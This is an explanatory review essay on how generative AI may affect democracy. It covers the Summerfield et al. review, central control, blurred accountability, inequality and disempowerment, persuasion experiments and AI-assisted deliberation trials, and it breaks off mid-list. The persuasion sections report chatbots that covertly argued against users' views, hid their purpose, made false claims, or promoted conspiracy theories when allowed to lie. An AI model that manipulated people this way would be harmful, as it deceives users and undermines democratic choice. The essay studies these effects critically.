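# Summerfield and co-authors' review of how advanced AI will affect democracy

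## What the review argues, and its case about the foundations of democracy

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have debated how generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, will affect democracy. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) briefly review this debate in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* They sort the possible effects into three kinds, describe the opportunities and dangers in each, and conclude that neither "exuberant optimism nor despairing pessimism" is the right stance.

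### The paper, its authors and its method

Summerfield, a psychologist at Oxford, posted the review as a 25-page preprint on 27 August 2024, in a year when half the world had elections. The revised version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 1 October 2025.

The two abstracts make the same points in the same order, but the authors make stronger claims in the second. In 2024 they wrote that AI "could pose" challenges, and that "it has also been argued" that it offers opportunities. In 2025 they wrote that it "clearly poses" challenges, and introduced the opportunities with "we argue". Because the 23 authors now argue for the opportunities themselves, rather than reporting what some people think, readers can fairly ask them for evidence.

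Eleven of the review's 23 authors listed a university affiliation in the preprint. Five came from civil society groups such as the British think tank Demos, two from the AI company Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The other four signed as independent contributors. All wrote in a personal capacity.

Summerfield and co-authors wrote a narrative review, meaning that they chose the studies they thought important and explained what those studies show together. They describe no search method, including databases, search terms or rules for excluding studies. They claim completeness only for a chart of experiments on political persuasion, which they say covers "all known studies" of its type. They also assess a good deal of their own work. At least 23 of the 128 entries in the preprint's reference list are works by one or more of them, and the true number may be higher because many entries with long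 author lists name only the first author. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field where the same people ran many of the early experiments. It matters most for persuasion and for AI-assisted discussion among citizens, where the review relies heavily on their own results.

### Three kinds of impact

Summerfield and co-authors start from the role of language in democracy. Political theorists disagree about what democracy essentially is. Some describe it as a contest among leaders for votes, others as a struggle among interest groups, and others as a way of reaching decisions together. People do all of these things by talking and writing. Candidates make speeches, lobbyists make their case, legislators draft laws, and citizens argue at town hall meetings. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write and converse, can take part in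 all of these activities. By early 2024, ChatGPT was producing more than 100 billion words a day.

Summerfield and colleagues divide AI's effects on democracy into three kinds. *Epistemic* impacts are effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and policies. The researchers fear large-scale misinformation, including deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for real ones), but hope voters will have better access to balanced information and fact-checking. *Material* impacts are effects on the institutions and processes that carry out democracy, such as elections, voter rolls, legislatures and public services. Activists could use AI to file more challenges to voter registrations than officials can review before a deadline, and a government could use it to tell people what their rights are. *Foundational* impacts are slower and broader effects on the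 principles behind democracy, including accountability, equality and dispersed power. AI might let officials escape responsibility for their actions, or let a government take in the views of thousands of people in their own words.

Summerfield and co-authors write that opportunities temper each class of danger, but showing that one offsets the other requires knowing how large each is. For the epistemic and material impacts, researchers can at least try to find out through experiments, election records and audits (tests that put set questions to a deployed AI system and score the answers). The part on foundational impacts rests mostly on argument, so its reasoning has to be sound. The only experiments cited there on the danger side measure how AI help changes the work of people with different skills.

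### Central control

One view, which the authors take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that democracy flourished in the twentieth century because the technology of the time favoured economies and states with dispersed power. No central office could gather and use everything that people on the spot knew, so many decisions were better left to them. AI could make central administration much cheaper and more capable. Some commentators go further and write of "turn-key authoritarianism", a system of control ready for use by whoever takes office.

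The preprint has little on how a streamlined bureaucracy would turn into an authoritarian one. Bruce Schneier, one of its 23 authors, has since described a mechanism in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, written with Nathan Sanders. He and Sanders point out that newly elected leaders famously struggle to get a large civil service to do what they want. If an AI model does the civil service's work, the leader only has to change its instructions. Human officials can stall, resign, talk to a journalist or insist on following the statute, but a model that follows its instructions does none of this unless someone builds it to.

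That friction isn't always good for democracy. A government that won an election by promising a benefit is entitled to have it paid, and an office that stalls is thwarting the voters. But an obedient system would carry out an unlawful order as well as it would a lawful promise. Much then depends on whether a court or a parliament can see the instructions and stop them, which the review doesn't discuss.

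Summerfield and co-authors also name surveillance among the foundational dangers in their introduction, but they don't return to it. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, on the forum LessWrong, does discuss it. Watching a population used to require many informants, police officers and analysts, and the amount they could read limited surveillance. AI removes much of that limit. The essay cites a 2019 index by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. These figures predate LLMs, and they show how far the tools had spread but not whether they weakened any democracy.

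The review offers no specific counterargument about central control. Near the end of the part on foundations, it makes a more general case that AI could create wealth, improve health and education, make public services work better and give citizens a larger role in making policy, all of which might raise confidence in democratic government. Only the larger role for citizens bears on who holds power, and the review bases that hope partly on trials of AI-assisted group decisions that some of its authors helped to run.

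Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, object to that hope. They argue that opinion data and formal models have none of the benefits of deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons before making a collective decision. People who deliberate question each other's assumptions and sometimes change their minds, and a machine-made digest of their earlier opinions leaves out that process. This is a strong objection to replacing discussion with a digest, but a much weaker one to using AI to help people hold the discussion, which is what several of the review's authors have in mind.

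### Blurred responsibility

Elected officials who fail can lose the next election, but that threat is weaker when voters can't tell who made a decision. Summerfield and colleagues worry that politicians will blame machines for decisions the machines had a part in. Their example comes from business. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice, the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions. The attempt failed and Air Canada had to pay the customer, so the case shows only that a company tried to shift blame this way.

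It was also an easy case, since one customer could point to one false statement. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe why the same remedy may fail when a government uses AI to decide on benefits or to pick people for investigation. A court can cross-examine an official about her reasons, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model, because the reasoning it displays may differ from the computation that produced its answer. A caseworker handles hundreds of decisions, while an AI system can process millions, far more than any appeals body can review. The supplier may also keep the model's inner workings and training data secret as trade secrets. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can also act on a hunch and write nothing down, but they worry about the combination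 of all three problems. Better methods for reading a model's reasoning would help with cross-examination but would not reduce the volume or the secrecy.

Summerfield and co-authors offer no specific reply here either, but a partial reply is possible. A legislature can make a named minister answerable for whatever a system decides, and voters can then punish the minister for bad results without understanding the software. This does little to help someone who has lost a benefit and wants to know why.

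### Private firms and public choices

Governments may fail to keep up with the speed and complexity of private AI development, leaving companies to make important choices about how AI shapes society. A few corporations in a handful of countries may also collect most of the wealth. Summerfield and co-authors suggest that both could lead people to see democracy as a system that serves elites, but they don't develop the argument further.

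Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a more direct route. The developer of a leading model writes a document, often called a constitution or model spec, that sets out what the model may do and which values it should follow. The developer then applies the document largely through post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. A government that buys the model also gets those values. No one threatens to cut off the government's access, and it may not notice the influence. This can be a problem even though the model is behaving exactly as its developer intended.

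How serious this is depends on how easily the buyer can change the defaults. Buyers can give a model their own instructions or train it further, and a country with enough computing power can run and adapt an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that chip supply remains concentrated, that public bodies tend to choose products that come with a support contract, and that someone in the country still has to decide whose values to build into the model. The danger therefore looks greatest for governments without technical staff, and modest for governments that have such staff and use them.

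The review offers the beginnings of an answer, though in its epistemic part, which mentions developers' efforts to seek public input on how models should handle contested questions. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, a co-author of the review, is the first author of one of these efforts, *Collective Constitutional AI*. Letting a sample of the public draft the rules is better than letting staff draft them, but the company still decides whether to hold the exercise and whether to use the result. Jackson and Woolley conclude more bluntly that policymakers should rely less on the views of people in the industry.

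### Inequality and lost faith

The review's longest argument about the foundations of democracy concerns inequality and has several steps. AI displaces some workers, including office and creative workers whose jobs had looked safe. This widens the gap between rich and poor, especially in developed countries. People who already think politics is rigged for the few become more convinced of it. They vote for populist parties with anti-democratic programmes, and the country starts to slide towards authoritarian rule.

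Summerfield and colleagues give the fullest case against this argument. They write that nobody knows how AI will affect employment, and that some forecasters expect new jobs. Early studies also found that LLMs tend to bring less skilled workers closer to the level of more skilled ones, which could let them compete on more equal terms. But those studies compare only people who are doing the task. They don't show what happens to workers whose employers no longer need a person to do it, or how income is divided between workers and the owners of the machines.

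Jackson and Woolley cite recent research in which unequal income or wealth strongly predicts the erosion of democracy, even in old democracies. This supports the later steps of the argument, though countries with different levels of inequality also differ in many other ways.

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) tested the step about lost faith more directly in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, after allowing for political and social differences. A survey can't show which attitude came first, so the researchers also ran two experiments, one with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom and one with about as many in the United States.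 They randomly assigned participants to read about a future in which AI either replaces labour or creates it, so that average differences between the groups could be attributed to what they read. Those who read that AI replaces labour reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI.

This confirms one step in the review's argument and shows that it can happen before jobs are lost, because expecting the losses was enough. The confirmation is limited. The study compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so some of the gap may come from the hopeful text raising trust, and a change in survey answers is very different from a vote for an authoritarian. Worry about jobs also need not turn people away from politics. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the largest group of respondents, 37.5%, expected broadly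 bad economic effects, and people who saw AI as a substitute for workers favoured taxing and regulating it. They also favoured limits on immigration, which is closer to the review's concerns.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

In the review's account, citizens keep their power throughout, and the danger lies in how they vote when they are angry. Since the preprint, several writers have developed a different argument, which starts from why governments listen to citizens. They do so partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, produce goods and fight wars. Citizens can refuse, so rulers have to offer them something in return. If AI does the work, rulers lose little when citizens refuse. Strikes, for example, get their power from stopping production, so they have little effect when machines can do the strikers' work.

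Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil and so depends less on taxing its people. Elections might continue but matter less and less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that citizens could once make up for a loss of power in one domain with power in another. For example, when the rich captured a country's political institutions, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. They expect AI to weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage at the same time. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes a similar case but describes the military part, in which autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might disobey, as the most speculative. Such forces would still need people to supply and maintain them.

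There are good reasons to doubt this argument. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet politicians in most democracies are nervous of offending them, which suggests that voting gives people power even when they do neither. A defender of the argument would answer that pensioners are protected by rules that working people still uphold and expect to benefit from later. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the comparison with oil states may apply more to countries where rulers had oil money before citizens had democratic institutions. No one knows, either, whether AI will replace human work as completely as the argument requires.

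But if it is right, the review's inequality argument leaves out dependence, and the omission changes which remedies would work. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens, who cannot vote the ruler out. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, claims that most people in these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A population can be comfortable, well served and fairly content and still have no way to make its government do anything. Shared wealth and better public services, which the review lists among AI's possible benefits to democracy, would ease the resentment in its argument but would not solve this problem. New channels for public opinion would inform a government of what people want without making it harder to ignore them.

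Starting from language, where LLMs most visibly enter politics, makes it easy to miss how much of citizens' leverage comes from work, taxes and military service. Tech Policy Press's *AI Inequality and Democratic Backsliding* treats the balance of power between labour and capital as the central issue and redistribution as the remedy. The form of redistribution matters, because cash payments leave citizens dependent on whoever makes them, whereas broad ownership of the machines would at least give the state a broad set of taxpayers to keep happy. A token tax could pay for generous support, and its proponents want it in law before governments lose the incentive to pass it. But it has the same difficulty as cash payments, because a state that lived on it would have to keep on good terms with the AI companies that paid it.

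## Experiments on whether AI can change political views

It is easier to test whether AI can persuade people than how it affects the foundations of democracy. The review's chart of persuasion experiments shows how far this testing had got by 2024. Much larger experiments have followed, and three of the review's authors, Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and Summerfield, helped run several of them.

### The evidence in 2024

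The studies in the chart measured people's attitudes after they received political messages written by an LLM. Summerfield and colleagues added an overall average but warned readers not to give it much weight, because the studies used different models, formats and issues.

In one study, messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised support among US voters for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%. Comparisons with human writers gave mixed results. GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than experts such as political consultants in one study, but in another Claude 3 Opus did no better than laypeople. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's articles and chatbots beat articles by professional writers in three of twelve comparisons and were no more persuasive overall. Its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations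 with a human.

The review also covers microtargeting, the tailoring of a political message to what is known about one person. It became notorious after the firm Cambridge Analytica took data from 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements. People rate LLM messages as more persuasive when the messages suit their personality, but none of the three studies that measured attitudes found a significant gain from targeting. These results are compatible because, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, people can think better of a message without changing their minds about its subject.

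Summerfield and colleagues concluded that AI's greatest potential, for the time being, was to produce persuasive content quickly and cheaply at "a roughly human level", rather than to make campaign messages much better. They warned that new models or new ways of prompting them could change this. They also suspected that conversation would work better than a fixed message, since doorstep canvassers had changed attitudes for long periods.

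### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Lisa Argyle, another of the review's authors, led two early US studies that tested whether conversation makes AI more persuasive on controversial issues. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in a far larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which consisted of three experiments with UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 LLMs for two to ten turns, and then rated the position again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each effect as the difference between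 these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They report it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the rating scale.

Sources differ on how many people took part. The preprint and the accepted manuscript of the *Science* version both give 76,977 participants, the sum of the totals for the three experiments. But Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a figure of more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). The larger figure probably includes many people who took part more than once and were counted each time.

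A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers' views by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them adding about 1.6 pp. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but which OpenAI had post-trained differently, were 3.5 pp apart. The researchers also did their own post-training, building a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of open models. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people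 without the resources of a government or large company can use the technique too.

The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Telling a model to be as persuasive as it could shifted views by 8.3 percentage points, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Techniques that psychologists regard well, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

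The researchers' automated checker rated 81% of those claims as accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

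Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain that the three earlier studies could have missed, so it is no longer correct to say that AI microtargeting has no effect. The review's practical judgement that microtargeting may matter less than people feared has still held up well. However, the models had only people's opinions, their reasons and some basic facts about them, much less than a chatbot could gather from months of private conversation. Any chatbot that answers a person's objections is also already tailoring its case to some extent, even with no prior information about them.

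### Voters and candidates

Most people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about issues like housing policy. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change these firmer opinions too. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) published alongside the study in *Nature*, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

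The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on existing supporters. Brewminate, which republished an account of the study, reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and that Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the Trump supporters' shift at 3.9 points and says the effects were larger in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

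These numbers don't translate directly into votes. One of the journal's referees pointed out that a person who goes from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The effect also depends on the subject. It reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the researchers tested a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This suggests that AI can persuade voters most on questions they haven't thought much about, which would make referendums and obscure local contests more vulnerable than presidential races.

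### AI against expert persuaders

The review judged AI to be roughly as persuasive as humans, but less than two years later Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported that it was more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they had leading models compete with ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

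| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers calculated these leads by pooling three experiments, in which AI moved people by about 13 percentage points on average. In the experiment with the debaters, the gap between them and the AI was 6.0 points. The researchers then invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The gap shrank to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

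A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims very closely predicted how far people's views moved. So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material in the same conversation, and there is little sign that it argued better.

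The lead is still real, since a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down and could run thousands of copies at once. But this suggests that the lead may not carry over to speech, where a listener can take in only so many words a minute. The Russian newspaper *Век*, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), reports an experiment in which an AI called about 4,300 Americans to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results varied with the topic and the person. A fair test of whether the lead carries over to speech would also have skilled humans make the calls.

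AI also persuaded people to donate more to charity in a fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could also get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. But changing minds and prompting action seem to be partly separate skills, because the fact-heavy conversations that shift opinions most are less effective at getting people to act.

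Most of the change in opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

### Conspiracy theories, accuracy and warnings

If a chatbot persuades by supplying facts, it might be better at convincing people of true claims than false ones. The review cites a hopeful example: three rounds of conversation with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, and the effects could last for two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests which parts of such conversations matter. An AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less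 effective.

But an AI can also supply what looks like evidence for a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that had been told it could lie and that argued either for or against the theory. On average the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Still, arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the damage from arguments for it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try.

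These protections depend on whoever runs the model, and a propagandist can choose an open model and leave out the instruction to be accurate. Audiences provide little protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

Warnings may help people resist political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in which the chatbot had less influence on those who saw its actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. In *Perceived political bias in large language models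 reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions among people who perceived it as politically biased. So the suspicion that protects people from propaganda can also make them harder to correct.

In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Perhaps people object more to a hidden agenda than to open persuasion, or are less defensive about conspiracy theories than about party politics.

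### From the survey to the campaign

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

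Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question about the policy with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate.

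This is the best evidence so far on the gap between the laboratory and daily life, because both effects come from the same experiment. It is not entirely clear why the gap is so large. The hidden arguments may have been weak, or the subject may seldom have come up. If it seldom came up, the effect could be larger in the final weeks of a campaign, when people talk about politics more. The experiment also covered only one policy. A shift of 1 point could matter in a close race if a widely used chatbot pushed all its users the same way, but the company that runs it, or someone with control over it, would have to take part.

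Campaigns also have to get people to talk to their chatbots. Simon argues that persuading people is the easy part and that getting their attention is the main constraint. Cost estimates support him. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) count the cost of getting voters to receive a message as well as accept it. By their estimate, as Simon reports it, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The review was right that AI makes persuasive content cheap, but the saving, though useful, is modest because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

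A low reply rate greatly reduces the average effect of persuasion by text message. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI texting, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). If, for instance, a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, the rate one campaign reported that year, 17,000 people respond. If each of them moves 10 points, the average shift among everyone texted is 0.017 × 10, or 0.17 points. If 40% of that lasts a month, as in the 2025 experiments, about 0.07 points remain. Even this may be too high, since few people are likely to spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot, the typical time in the contest with the debaters.

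Campaigns that use AI may also lose some goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research makes participants see the messages and ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate. In their experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom, they found penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

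Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. He is right that nobody has shown a large effect on an actual electorate. But a shift of a fraction of a percentage point would be very hard to detect among everything else in a campaign, so the lack of evidence counts much more strongly against a large effect than a small one.

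The attention problem is also much smaller for companies that run general-purpose chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week. Kalla's result suggests that such a chatbot would achieve little by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. A voter who asks a chatbot outright which candidate to support may be easier to persuade, because that voter has chosen the kind of conversation that changed people's views most.

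## Trials of AI in deliberation and collective decisions

Summerfield and colleagues place more hope in neutral AI that helps citizens talk to each other, find common ground and make themselves heard in large numbers than in chatbots that argue for one side, as those in the persuasion experiments did. The main experiments on neutral AI were mostly short and online.

### Better conversations

One of the review's examples is an assistant that suggests more considerate wording. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three rewordings of their message before it was sent: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could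 send one, edit it or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

The assistant mostly benefited the partners of the people who received its suggestions. These partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to hold other views. The recipients didn't find the conversation any better, though they also became more respectful of opponents. As the researchers wanted, the assistant didn't change anyone's views on guns. They found no effect nearly three months later, so a platform would probably have to keep such an assistant switched on to maintain the benefits.

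Another example is weaker than the review makes it sound. Summerfield and colleagues write that adding LLMs to mixed-gender groups of Afghans improved the range of ideas that women contributed. But *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, 2023) did not test an LLM. Its agent used an older kind of neural network to sort messages into issues, ideas and arguments, then replied according to preset rules, such as by asking someone to back up an idea. The 240 participants, all young, educated and able to write in English, discussed the fall of Kabul in groups of four. Women's ideas increased most clearly in groups with no men. In the mixed groups, the researchers set the agent to respond more favourably to women's posts, and they didn't tell participants beforehand what the agent was. A public body that did the same in a real consultation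 would face fair complaints about taking sides.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of AI before a discussion instead of during it. In the trial, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had answered similar questions in writing. The gain came from groups that had members on both sides of the issue.

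The same model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to people who had picked up its patterns. The researchers checked its scores against another model's and checked 108 messages by hand. They also found that people who used the chatbot tended to change their minds before they met their group, while the others did so after the discussion. So even a neutral chatbot can cause some people to change their minds in a private chat that the rest of the group never sees, rather than in the group discussion.

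### Writing a statement the group can accept

The best-tested system for finding common ground is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The full study, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, appeared in *Science* two months after the review's preprint. Five of its authors, including Summerfield, also wrote the review. The system works like this:

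1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second LLM, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule under which near-identical statements don't split the vote.
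5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft new candidates. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults in total. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. These mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

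The process also brought groups closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. However, groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation in general, rather than AI specifically, may explain the effect. AI is faster than a human mediator, writing a statement in seconds, and may be able to handle far more people.

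The researchers then tried the system on a representative sample of 200 people, in an online version of a citizens' assembly (a randomly chosen group of citizens who discuss public policy). Over three one-hour sessions, opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

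Shifts like these could mean that the machine steers people towards its own leanings. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw favoured it, and found no significant link. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, which a simple left-wing slant wouldn't explain. These findings are reasonable evidence against accidental steering, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. They don't rule out deliberate steering by whoever runs the system.

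Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 29% in the first statements and rose to 36% after the critiques, which is evidence against the related worry that the system drowns out minorities. Even so, people's own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Other critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) suspect that some statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a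 disagreement they have not settled. That works when the statement says plainly what people disagree about, but approval ratings can't show whether it does. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

### Several statements instead of one

Another way to avoid false consensus is to publish several statements that may contradict each other. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) combine LLMs with social choice, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective outcome. They prove that their method gives every large enough group of like-minded people a form of representation. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and the review.

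Suppose there are *n* people and room for *k* statements, and each person would give any possible statement a rating for how well it captures their view. The list satisfies *balanced justified representation* if we can match every person to one statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group of people, possible statement *a* and rating *t* meet all three of these conditions:

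- the group has at least *n*/*k* members;
- every member would rate *a* at *t* or higher;
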